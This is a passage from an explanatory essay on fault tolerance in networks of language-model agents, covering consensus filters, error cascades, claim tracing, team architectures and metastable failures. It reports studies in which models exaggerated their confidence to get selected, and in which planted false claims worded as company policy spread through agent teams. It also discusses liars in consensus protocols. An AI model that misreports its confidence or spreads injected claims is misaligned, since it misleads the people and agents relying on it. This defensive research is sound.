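Building a robust network in this way is much easier than checking whether an existing one is robust. A network of seven agents has 966 pairs of groups to check, and a network of thirty has about 103 trillion. Zhang and colleagues proved that the checking problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

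They also found that robustness and connectivity go together in several common models of random networks, so the bad cases need a particular structure. Engineers could easily create that structure by accident, for example by running four agents in each of two data centres with few links between the centres.

### Why W-MSR needs 2F + 1

Suppose F is 1 and an honest agent with the value 800 has two neighbours, a faulty one that always sends 800 and an honest one that sends 900. The agent drops the 900 and stays at 800. If it had a second honest neighbour with the value 900, it would drop one 900, keep the other and move to about 833.

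For honest agents to converge, some agent in the group with the highest values, or in the group with the lowest, has to use an honest value from outside its group. Up to F of its outside neighbours may be faulty, and it may discard the values of F honest ones, so with 2F + 1 outside neighbours it keeps at least one honest value. If the network is (2F + 1)-robust, one of the two groups always contains an agent with that many outside neighbours, so the gap between the highest and lowest honest values keeps shrinking towards zero.

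LeBlanc and colleagues also proved that 2F-robustness is not always enough. For every F, they constructed a 2F-robust network in which the honest agents can fail to agree. For F = 1, the network has ten agents, and two of them are stuck in the same way as the agent with the value 800.

Requiring (2F + 1)-robustness is stricter than necessary for some networks. Seven agents that can all message one another are 4-robust, the maximum for seven, so the condition covers only F = 1. But the exact requirement is that the honest agents form an (F + 1)-robust network among themselves. If two of the seven are faulty, the five honest ones form a 3-robust network, so F = 2 also works. The advantage of the stricter condition is that it guarantees the exact requirement is met whichever agents are faulty.

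F limits only how many faulty neighbours each honest agent has, so a large network can contain many more than F faulty agents if they are spread out. This makes the rule attractive for networks where nobody could estimate the total number of faults.

Anand and Pappas also tried a neighbours-only filter with language models, on a dense network that meets the theoretical condition with up to four traitors. In that range the agents usually agreed without the filter, and adding it made little difference. Anand and Pappas suggest that the topology already provided enough robustness. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their other experiment, in which the filter helped a great deal even though the topology was the most robust possible, with every agent able to hear all the others.

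### From numbers to answers

W-MSR needs values it can order, while the ticket agents mostly exchange things like diagnoses and code. Designers can get around this by attaching a number to each answer, such as the sender's confidence. In CP-WBFT, for example, agents adopt answers from neighbours that report higher confidence than their own. But a dishonest agent can also lie about its confidence.

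Agents may exaggerate even when none has been planted to lie. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models restate their confidence in fixed answers under rules that rewarded them for being among the most confident. On a scale from 0 to 1, reported confidence was on average 0.218 higher than when the models were asked neutrally, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

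These models had information about what they could gain, so they may have exaggerated more than agents in an ordinary network would. Zhou and colleagues propose payments and random checks that make honest reporting the best strategy. Their system relies on a central platform, which a decentralised network doesn't have.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, let the receiver judge each answer instead. Their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), works as follows:

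1. Answer: Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. The scoring prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently, evaluate the proposed answer and return a single number.
2. Score the neighbours: The agents send their answers to their neighbours. Each agent scores the answers it receives with the same prompt and ignores any confidence that the senders report.
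3. Drop: Of the answers that scored below its own, each agent drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. Revise: The agent's model sees its own answer and the remaining ones, with the highest scores first. The prompt tells it to prefer answers with high scores but to keep its own if it believes that is correct. The agent then scores its revised answer and returns to step 2.

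Suppose F is 2, and an agent gives its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. It drops the answers with 0.4 and 0.1 and uses the other two to revise its own. If it had given its own answer 0.3, it would have dropped only the answer with 0.1.

Lee and colleagues ran six rounds in each test, which takes 91 model calls for seven agents. They count honest agents that give wrong answers as Byzantine, so F has to include agents that make mistakes as well as those that lie.

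### A weaker guarantee

SAC drops only the lowest-scoring answers, because a high score is supposed to be a good sign. Each agent therefore ignores at most F neighbours in a round, whereas W-MSR may ignore F above and F below.

If each agent ignores F neighbours, the network's robustness falls by at most F, so an (F + 1)-robust network remains at least 1-robust. In a 1-robust network, at least one agent can reach all the others, directly or through other agents. The filter therefore can't split the network into groups that receive nothing from one another.

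This lets SAC use a larger F with the same topology. Seven agents can form a 4-robust network, which is enough for SAC with F = 3. For W-MSR, the general condition for F = 3 is 7-robustness, which no network of seven agents can reach.

In exchange, SAC guarantees less. W-MSR's 2F + 1 allows for F faulty neighbours, so at least one number from an honest neighbour gets through. SAC doesn't allow for them, so the only answer that gets through may come from a faulty neighbour.

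Suppose A and B are reliable, C is a liar, and all three can message one another. With F = 1, this network meets SAC's condition because it is 2-robust. If A and B each give the other's answer the lowest score, they drop each other's answers and revise their own using only C's. Filtering then disconnects A and B from each other, although Lee and colleagues write that the reliable agents remain connected to one another after filtering.

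Lee and colleagues also give a lower bound on the scores of the answers that an agent keeps. Each of them scores at least as high as the lowest score that the agent gives to any reliable agent's answer. For a reliable agent, there are two cases:

- If the kept answer scored at least as high as the agent's own, the bound holds, because the agent's own answer comes from a reliable agent.
- If it scored lower, the agent must already have dropped F other answers that scored no higher. This makes F + 1 low-scoring neighbours, of which at most F are faulty. At least one is therefore reliable, and its answer scored no higher than the kept one.

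Neither result proves that the agents reach the right answer, or even the same answer. The bound still holds if a reliable agent scores a wrong answer 0.9 and a right one 0.4, so the protocol works only as well as the agents score answers.

### When the scoring agent is faulty

The argument for the lower bound relies on the scoring agent being reliable, although Lee and colleagues state the bound for every agent. Suppose F is 1 and a weak agent scores its own wrong answer 0.2, a liar's answer 0.3, and two reliable neighbours' answers 0.8 and 0.9. The agent drops nothing, because no neighbour scored below 0.2. It therefore keeps the liar's answer, whose score of 0.3 is below 0.8, the lowest score for a reliable agent's answer.

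A weak agent may also have more than F faulty neighbours, because the limit applies only to the neighbours of reliable agents.

A low self-score may do little harm. When the agent revises its answer, the prompt shows the liar's 0.3 below the two higher scores, and the model may well ignore the liar's answer. Overconfidence is more dangerous. Suppose the weak agent gave its own wrong answer 0.95 and, because of the same mistake, gave the two correct answers only 0.1 and 0.2. It would then drop the correct answer it scored 0.1, keep the liar's answer at 0.3, and probably stick to its own. Lee and colleagues name this as a key way SAC could fail.

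*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well models score answers. Twelve models answered 420 questions and scored all the answers without seeing which model wrote them. Most gave their own answers higher scores than the other models gave them.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with its average score from the others, but only 0.538 with its score for itself. This supports letting the receiver score an answer rather than trusting the sender. But SAC also uses each agent's score for itself to decide which answers it can drop, so it still depends partly on the less accurate score.

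The correlation of 0.904 is for scores averaged over eleven judges and many questions. A SAC agent's own judgement of a single answer is likely to be less accurate. Margalit and colleagues also found that the model whose answer always came first scored 0.39 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than it did when the order was random. SAC agents score all their neighbours' answers in one prompt, so the order might affect which ones they drop.

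### Tests with a liar who claims certainty

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT, mostly in networks of seven agents with F = 3. Four agents were strong, two were weak but honest, and one was an adversary. The adversary sent an answer that a weak model had given to a different question, and always reported a confidence of 1.0.

On 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the strong agents used GPT-4o mini and the weak ones used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Other tests used newer models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol on problems from the HMMT-25 mathematics contest. That test had three adversaries, four strong agents and no weak ones. The ranges below cover the different topologies, all 4-robust.

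| Test | Strong agents right before any messages | Honest majority right with CP-WBFT | Honest majority right with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 77–81% | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 83–85% | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| MATH-500 | 68–69% | 47–50% | 73–75% |
| AIME 2025 | 74–78% | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

CP-WBFT's poor performance here is unsurprising, since no honest agent can report more confidence than the liar's 1.0, and the original tests by Zheng and colleagues included no such lies. In the MATH test, a single liar reduced the strong agents' accuracy from about 80% to between 41% and 50%. With SAC, their accuracy ended between 77% and 80%.

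Apart from some of the AIME runs, SAC's lead on mathematics problems is largest on HMMT-25. But the four honest agents had answered every problem correctly before they exchanged any messages, so a simple vote among all seven would have been right every time. SAC prevented most of the harm from communicating with liars, but the honest agents would have done better without communicating.

The other tests also need a simple vote for comparison. In most of them, the honest majority with SAC did about as well as a strong agent did alone, or slightly better. SAC most clearly helped weak agents on MATH-500, where their accuracy rose from 42–44% to 55–60%. On the 100 MATH problems, weak agents gained only 4 to 13 percentage points with SAC, compared with 17 to 33 with CP-WBFT. CP-WBFT pulled all the honest agents towards similar answers, which helped the weak ones and hurt the strong ones.

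Lee and colleagues also varied the number of adversaries from one to three, replacing a weak agent each time. With SAC, the honest majority was right on 83–97% of 30 MATH problems, and accuracy didn't fall consistently as adversaries were added. In networks of nine agents with one adversary, the majority was right on 87–90%. With only 30 problems, one answer changes the result by more than three percentage points, so these tests can't reveal small effects. Nor do they show how SAC would work in a network of hundreds of agents.

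The larger uncertainty is how SAC would cope with a more deceptive adversary. An answer to a different question is about the easiest kind of wrong answer to detect, especially for an agent that first solves the problem itself. A more deceptive adversary could send a mistake that the other agents are likely to make too, and could add a persuasive false argument or instructions meant to raise its score. Lee and colleagues tested none of these attacks.

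All their questions had a known right answer, and the strong agents could usually find it alone. The ticket agents' decision about C's change is harder. Suppose B has asked the theatre and objects that the times are wrong, while A, D and E share C's assumption that they are right. A scores its own approval and those of C, D and E at 0.9, and B's objection at 0.3. With F = 1, A drops the lowest-scoring message, B's objection, which is the only correct one.

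## How do errors spread through a network, and does its shape matter?

Several ticket agents may share C's belief about local time because they run on the same model or because they picked it up from one another. Suppose only C's instructions contain the outdated line. C mentions in a message that the site stores performance times in local time. D relies on this when it writes a test, and E copies it from D's test into the documentation. F finds the claim in all three places and treats it as an established fact. This is the start of an error cascade, in which agents adopt one agent's mistake and pass it on until it has spread through much of the network.

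### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a network round by round, much as epidemiologists follow an infection. Their model has four ingredients:

- The adoption probability, sᵢ(t), is the chance that agent i holds the claim in round t. An agent holds the claim if its output states it or depends on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count.
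- The passing rate, β, is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in a round because of one particular neighbour that holds it.
- The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round, because it forgets it, checks it or accepts a correction.
- The adjacency matrix, A, is a table of ones and zeros that describes the topology. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages, and 0 if it doesn't.

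Each round then updates every agent's adoption probability:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

The first part is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim and at least one neighbour convinced it. The product ∏ multiplies together each neighbour's chance of failing to convince the agent.

Suppose β is 0.37, and D doesn't yet hold the claim. D reads messages from C, which holds it, and from E, which holds it with probability 0.5. C fails to convince D with probability 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, and E fails with probability 1 − 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.815. Both fail with probability 0.63 × 0.815 ≈ 0.51, so D adopts the claim with probability of about 0.49.

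This treats every message as a new, independent attempt. That suits an agent like F, which becomes more confident each time it sees the claim. It is less suitable for an agent that has already asked the theatre, since hearing the claim from a fifth neighbour shouldn't change its mind.

### When a small error grows

At the start of a cascade, all adoption probabilities are small. Nearly every agent is still open to the claim, so 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1. Two neighbours rarely convince the same agent in the same round, so we can simply add up their chances:

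sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β∑ⱼaᵢⱼsⱼ(t)

If every agent reads k others and all have the same adoption probability, each round multiplies that probability by 1 − δ + βk. When some agents have more links than others, the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix, ρ(A), replaces k. The error grows if this multiplier exceeds 1, which happens when βρ(A) > δ.

The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra hop in the long run. A route may visit the same agent more than once. If six agents can all message one another, each has 5 routes of one hop, 25 of two hops and 125 of three, so the radius is 5. In a star of the same six agents, the centre has 5 routes of one hop, but each worker can only reply to the centre, so there are also 5 routes of two hops, then 25 of three. The number grows fivefold every two hops, so the radius is √5 ≈ 2.24.

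| Topology of six agents | Spectral radius | Recovery can stop growth only if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 5 | 0.20 |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 |
| One-way chain | 0 | no limit |

The last column follows because δ is a probability and can't exceed 1. If βρ(A) is above 1, no recovery rate is high enough.

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from runs with five agents. When all five could read one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so a small error would grow about 2.5-fold per round. If the same rates held for six ticket agents while G was offline, the growth factor would be 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 5 ≈ 2.8. Starting from C alone, the full formula gives an average of 2.8 agents holding the claim after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three.

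Better recovery alone can't prevent this. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round, each would already have convinced 0.37 × 5 = 1.85 others on average. To stop the growth, the agents must also become less likely to believe one another, or read fewer messages.

### A chain that breaks the rule

A one-way chain has a radius of zero because every route ends at the last agent, so by the threshold an error in a chain should never grow. But in the same experiments, the claim reached 92% of the agents within five rounds in a chain of five where each agent read only the one before it. The fitted values were β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005.

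The threshold describes whether an error keeps multiplying as it circulates. In a chain, an error doesn't circulate, but it can still pass through every agent once. With β = 0.92, it crosses all four links without delay about 72% of the time (0.92⁴). With δ = 0.005, each agent it reaches holds it for about 200 rounds on average. The error would eventually fade, as the threshold implies, but long after the five rounds had ended. A designer who used the spectral radius to choose a safe topology would pick the chain, which would be the wrong choice for any task that ends when the last agent finishes.

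Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found a similar mismatch. A small Qwen model had to update a record twelve times in a row, following fixed rules. Their measure of error growth, which also uses a spectral radius, ranked the chain as the safest of three topologies. In practice, the chain's total error was about 1.7 times that of a mesh, where agents critique one another and vote, and 1.8 times that of a star, where a judge combines four proposals.

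Parks and Alharthi attribute this to the new errors that agents add at each step. A chain passes on every small error, while combining four independent proposals roughly halves the random part of the error. But the chain used only one agent per step and the other topologies used at least four, so the result reflects redundancy as much as shape. The star was also less stable when the researchers changed a number in the starting record. Its final result moved by 444 on average, compared with 247 for the mesh and 238 for the chain.

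For a task with a fixed number of steps, it makes more sense to follow the error along each path to the end, which requires no assumption about the long run. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly an error in each agent's input affects its output, multiplies these effects along each path and adds the results. For example, if each agent passes on 60% of an error, 36% is left after two agents, and where two such paths meet, the total is 72%.

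Across six kinds of workflow, the predicted ranking of conditions by how far errors spread correlated at about 0.84 with the measured ranking. The predictions were less accurate about the size of the effect, missing by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was only slightly better than a simpler method that ignores the paths, which missed by 0.25 to 0.26.

The same experiments suggest that where an error enters can matter more than how it spreads. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error in the input all agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. For the ticket site, an old copy of the theatre's calendar that every agent reads is probably more dangerous than one outdated line in C's instructions.

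### What the passing rate hides

The fitted values of β and δ come from a case where errors spread easily. Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted an agent as infected once its output contained the codeword. The codeword had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to doubt or correct it, and recovery rates near zero are unsurprising. The fitting procedure also started every agent at the same partial level of infection, rather than starting with one infected agent. In the chain, the model's first agent could never rise above its starting level, because it reads no other agent's output. The value of 0.92 therefore does not cleanly measure spread over a single hop.

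Tests with meaningful claims also produced large cascades. Xie and colleagues used six common software frameworks to build teams of three or four agents, and put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. In five frameworks every agent ended up using the notice, and in the sixth 89% did, even though the teams included agents whose job was to review the work.

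When the false claim arrived in an ordinary message instead, its wording mattered a great deal. A bare claim rarely reached the final result, but one with a phrase like "per company policy" did so in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. The passing rate therefore depends on the claim and the team, so a rate measured in one case can't be assumed to hold in another. The model also fitted these attacks less well. It was typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for the codeword in the fully connected network.

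The passing rate also varied with the topology. It was 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the fully connected network, where every agent read every other. Perhaps an agent pays less attention to each message when it reads more of them. Multiplying these rates by the spectral radius for five agents gives 0.67 × 2 = 1.34 for the star and 0.37 × 4 = 1.48 for the fully connected network. A small error would then grow nearly as fast in the star as in the fully connected network, 2.3-fold per round compared with 2.5-fold.

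### Enough links to check, few enough to contain

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) examines more directly how adding links affects a network. Links spread errors, but they also let agents compare answers. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, and takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours. Each agent then needs 16 neighbours for its vote to be right 90% of the time.

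Suppose that an agent with a wrong claim exposes each of its 16 neighbours to the claim 0.12 times on average before someone corrects the agent, and that a third of these exposures succeed. The agent then convinces 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64 others on average, so the error dies out. If two thirds of the exposures succeed, it convinces 1.28 others and the error grows. In that case no network can meet both requirements, because removing enough links to stop the error would make the votes too unreliable. The W-MSR filter has the same conflict, since it needs an r-robust network with many links between groups.

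The conflict is worse when neighbours share a model, because sixteen of them may add little to the accuracy of a vote, but an agent can still pick up an error from any one of them.

Niu and colleagues also show that the danger of extra links depends on whether agents send more messages when they have more links. If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages and splits them among its neighbours, an agent with more neighbours sends fewer to each. In their model, the number of links then has no effect on whether a new error grows. In simulations with a finite number of agents, however, the number of links still affected how often large outbreaks happened.

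One experiment tested the effect of links with six copies of the model grok-4.3. One agent held a false claim, and the others had to decide whether to believe it or their own source. The agent convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours in a ring, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours, and 1.67 when everyone was linked. But the prompts gave a reliability score for every source, and the model always followed the higher score. Two of the six sources scored lower than the false report, so on average exactly a third of the exposed agents adopted the claim in all three networks. The experiment therefore confirms that more links mean more exposures, but it can't show how easily agents convince one another when they aren't given scores.

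### Tracing claims to their source

Changing the topology is often impractical, because each agent's job depends on which agents it can talk to. Xie and colleagues therefore leave the links alone and place a program between the agents to read every message before delivery. The program records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. On the ticket site, F could see from this record that the documentation, D's test and C's message all go back to one source.

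The program handles a message in four steps:

1. Split: A language model breaks the message into claims small enough to check one at a time.
2. Compare: A smaller model compares each claim with those that the program has already confirmed. A claim is green if the confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it and yellow if they do neither.
3. Check: In the strict setting, the program looks for outside evidence on every yellow claim. In the balanced setting, it does this only for claims from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make decisions. In the fast setting, it passes yellow claims on with a warning.
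4. Release or return: If any claim is red, the program returns the message with the evidence against it, and the sender has to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, the program removes the red claims and delivers the rest.

Xie and colleagues tested this with three frameworks, three kinds of task and three ways of wording a false claim. The first row makes the comparison with agents that review their own messages before sending them. The figures for resource use are averages per usable, uninfected result. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

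| Protection | Runs without the false claim in the final result | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Tracing, fast | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Tracing, balanced | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Tracing, strict | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

The strict setting uses nearly three times as many tokens as the fast one for a gain of five percentage points. Some individual results were weaker than these averages. With one framework and one style of wording, the fast setting protected only 58% of runs.

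Detecting errors without blocking them did little to protect the network. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking step, only 3% of runs ended uninfected, about the same as with no protection. These runs also used more tokens than unprotected runs.

The protection seems to work by lowering the passing rate, β. In one fully connected team of four, the fitted β fell from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents that held the claim at the end fell from 76% to 17% in the fast setting and 8% in the strict one. The estimated recovery rate, δ, did not rise. Under the threshold condition, the error should still grow by about 15% per round, because 0.05 × 3 is greater than the fitted δ of zero. That is slow enough to limit the error in a short task, but an agent network that runs for months would give it far more time to spread.

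The program also depends on its list of confirmed claims. If it wrongly confirms that the site uses local time, perhaps because it checked an old manual, it will then mark B's correct objection red and send it back for rewriting. The outside evidence in the tests came from a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built, and the ticket agents would need an equally good source for everything they discuss. The design also makes the network less decentralised, since one program reads every message and decides which claims count as confirmed.

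### Comparing whole architectures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of team with a single agent. It tested 260 combinations of team, model and task, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. All teams had the same tools and a similar computing budget.

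In independent teams, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams have an orchestrator that divides the work and checks the results. In decentralised teams, agents debate as equals. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and some direct links between workers.

The best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These are trace-level factors, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the text that the agents produce along the way. They are meant to capture the extra work that coordination failures cause. The task-level factor is simpler, being the team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their overall success rates imply even smaller values:

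| Architecture | Trace-level factor | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Independent teams therefore failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among independent agents, because these agents never coordinate, and such teams used only 58% more tokens than a single agent. It is unclear, then, how coordination failures could have caused so much extra work. In a statistical model of all 260 combinations, the trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own on success.

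The benefit of an orchestrator looks more modest in counts of particular mistakes. Logical contradictions appeared at a rate of 16.8% with independent agents, 11.5% with decentralised teams and 9.1% with centralised ones. For forgotten context, the rates were 24.1%, 11.2% and 8.3%. Most of the improvement came from letting agents communicate at all, and a smaller part came from adding a central orchestrator.

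The task affected success far more than whether the team was centralised or decentralised. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63% of the time and decentralised teams 61%, compared with 35% for a single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams succeeded 28% of the time and decentralised teams 33%, compared with 57% for a single agent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but later models may also plan worse in teams, because splitting up a task that has no separate parts only adds messages.

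### One faulty agent

Kim and colleagues didn't plant faults, so their results can't show how each shape copes with an unreliable member. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six small systems. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, and in others a program inserted mistakes into its messages. The systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on code, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

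Performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one.

This is weaker evidence against flat networks than it looks, because there were only two systems of each kind and they differed in their prompts and roles as well as their shape. One flat system had two agents, and the other was a single model playing several characters. One linear system and one flat system were tested only on code, where faults did the most damage, which may have widened the gap.

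The main comparison also never tested a hierarchy with a faulty judge. In a separate test on code, Huang and colleagues found that corrupting the agent that hands out work did more harm than corrupting the agent that carries out the instructions, in both systems they tested. One system scored 25.3 with the first fault and 29.3 with the second. The other scored 22.0 and 26.8.

Two changes helped the more fragile systems. The first, called Challenger, adds a line to every agent's instructions telling it to question what others send. The second, called Inspector, is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. In a linear team of three that writes code, the results were:

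| Fault | No protection | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

In the study's best case, the team with both changes recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to faulty instructions. Challenger alone recovered 83% of the loss from faulty instructions and 88% of the loss from inserted mistakes, without any central checker. It slightly lowered the score when nothing was wrong, presumably because agents sometimes challenged correct work.

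Checking can fail because agents may trust a description more than the thing it describes. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the agents noticed a bug in some code, but they accepted the code when a comment beside the same bug said that someone had corrected it.

### Is a checking hub worth the risk?

A hub can compare answers that no other agent sees together, and it can stop an error before anyone else reads it. But its position also makes its own errors unusually dangerous. Xie and colleagues tested two star-shaped teams and found that a false claim infected every agent when they gave it to the hub. When they gave it to a worker, the infection rates were only 10% and 16%.

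This limits the benefit. Suppose each of the seven ticket agents sends one harmful error a day, and any error nobody catches spreads to everyone. Without checks, seven errors spread each day. If A checks all messages from the other six and catches 90% of their errors, 0.6 get through. A's own error still spreads, so the total is 1.6. This is a large improvement, but A now causes more than half of the remaining errors, and even if it caught every error from the others, one a day would remain. Having B check A's messages equally well would reduce the total to 0.7, if B can see the mistakes that A misses.

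The evidence suggests that having a check matters more than the network's shape. Kim and colleagues found that teams of equals that debated did about as well as teams with an orchestrator, and Huang and colleagues got most of the benefit of an inspector by telling ordinary agents to challenge one another. The ticket agents could therefore keep their direct links and give each change a different reviewer who can hold it back. Changing the reviewer wouldn't make any one review more accurate, but a persistent fault in A would affect only the changes that A reviews.

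## When does a network's own correction make things worse?

Most corrections in a network come after some delay, which can make them enlarge an error. For example, a reviewer who can hold back a change needs time to read it, and the site may have changed before the reviewer decides.

### Correcting an old error

Suppose the ticket site works best with 1,000 customers on it, and agent A keeps the number there by moving people between the site and a waiting room. The error is the number of customers above 1,000. Every minute, A reads the error and removes k times that many people, or lets people in if the error is negative. With an up-to-date reading, an error e becomes

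e − ke = (1 − k)e

The error shrinks as long as 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so any strength k between 0 and 2 works. If A's reading is always one minute old, the rule changes to

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k × e(t − 1)

The table shows both cases for k = 1.2, after 100 extra customers arrive at minute 0.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with an up-to-date reading | 100 | −20 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
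| Error with a reading one minute old | 100 | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 | −255 | 333 |

With the old reading, A does nothing in the first minute because the reading dates from before the surge, when the error was zero. In the second minute it removes 120 people, which is slightly too many. In the third it removes another 120, because its reading still shows an excess of 100.

For k above 1/4, the size of these swings is multiplied by √k each minute, so they die out only if k is below 1. At k = 1.2 they grow by about 10% a minute. Longer delays lower the limit further, to 0.62 for a reading two minutes old and 0.28 for one five minutes old. With k = 0.2, A would be safe in all these cases but would need about ten minutes to remove 90% of an error, even with up-to-date readings.

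For learned agents, these exact limits are only an analogy, because a language model has no fixed k and may react strongly to an error one time and ignore it the next. Du and Chan propose that a slow model call acts like a delay, in which case engineers could use similar limits for language models. But Du and Chan also call the lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem of their field.

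*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the general pattern. It models agents that adapt to rewards and punishments from an institution that reacts late. Above a critical delay, the system oscillates or runs away. Agents that exploit every lull in enforcement set off oscillations, while agents that learn from their whole record of punishments resist them.

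### Failures that outlast their cause

Delay does more damage when the correction uses up capacity that the network needs for recovery. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second and normally receives 60. A short surge creates such a long queue that clients give up before they get an answer, and each client then sends its request up to three more times. After the surge, new requests return to 60 per second, but retries can raise the total to 240 attempts per second, which keeps the server at full capacity, mostly processing requests that clients have already given up on.

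A metastable failure is a breakdown that sustains itself after its original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a general account of such failures. The system starts in a vulnerable state, where it works well but has little room for error. A trigger then overloads it, and a loop such as the one between timeouts and retries sustains the overload even after the trigger is removed. In a commentary on the paper, Brooker (2021) objected that control engineers and operations researchers already knew this kind of problem well.

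Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is efficient. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, can handle 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache loses its contents at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

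Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35% of incidents involved a spike in load. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. The study covers only failures serious enough for companies to report publicly, so it probably misses shorter ones.

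*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the underlying fault is a combination of parts that each act to stabilise themselves but destabilise one another. In a case from a large gaming platform, a manager program had to keep enough servers active. If a server missed its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After some servers crashed, the remaining ones were so busy that they missed their signals too. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake up, so the load on each active server rose again. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

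Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to start. They prove that it recovers from temporary crashes, assuming that servers stop missing signals as soon as enough of them are active.

### How retries multiply

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. Suppose a ticket agent calls a booking tool, the tool calls a payment service, and the service calls a database. If each of the three callers retries three times, it makes up to four attempts, so one request can reach the database 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times.

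A request leads to 64 attempts only if every attempt fails. If the database fails half the time, at random, the average is two attempts per request, and at a failure rate of 90% it is about ten. Retries therefore add little load when failures are rare, and the most when the database is least able to handle it. Allowing retries at only one layer limits the number of attempts to four, but that layer may have to repeat work that the others have already done.

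Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced a metastable failure in vLLM, a program that runs a language model for many clients at once. Calls arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second surge, when they arrived at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. The surge left about 182 seconds of work in the queue, so by the time a new call reached the front, its client had given up.

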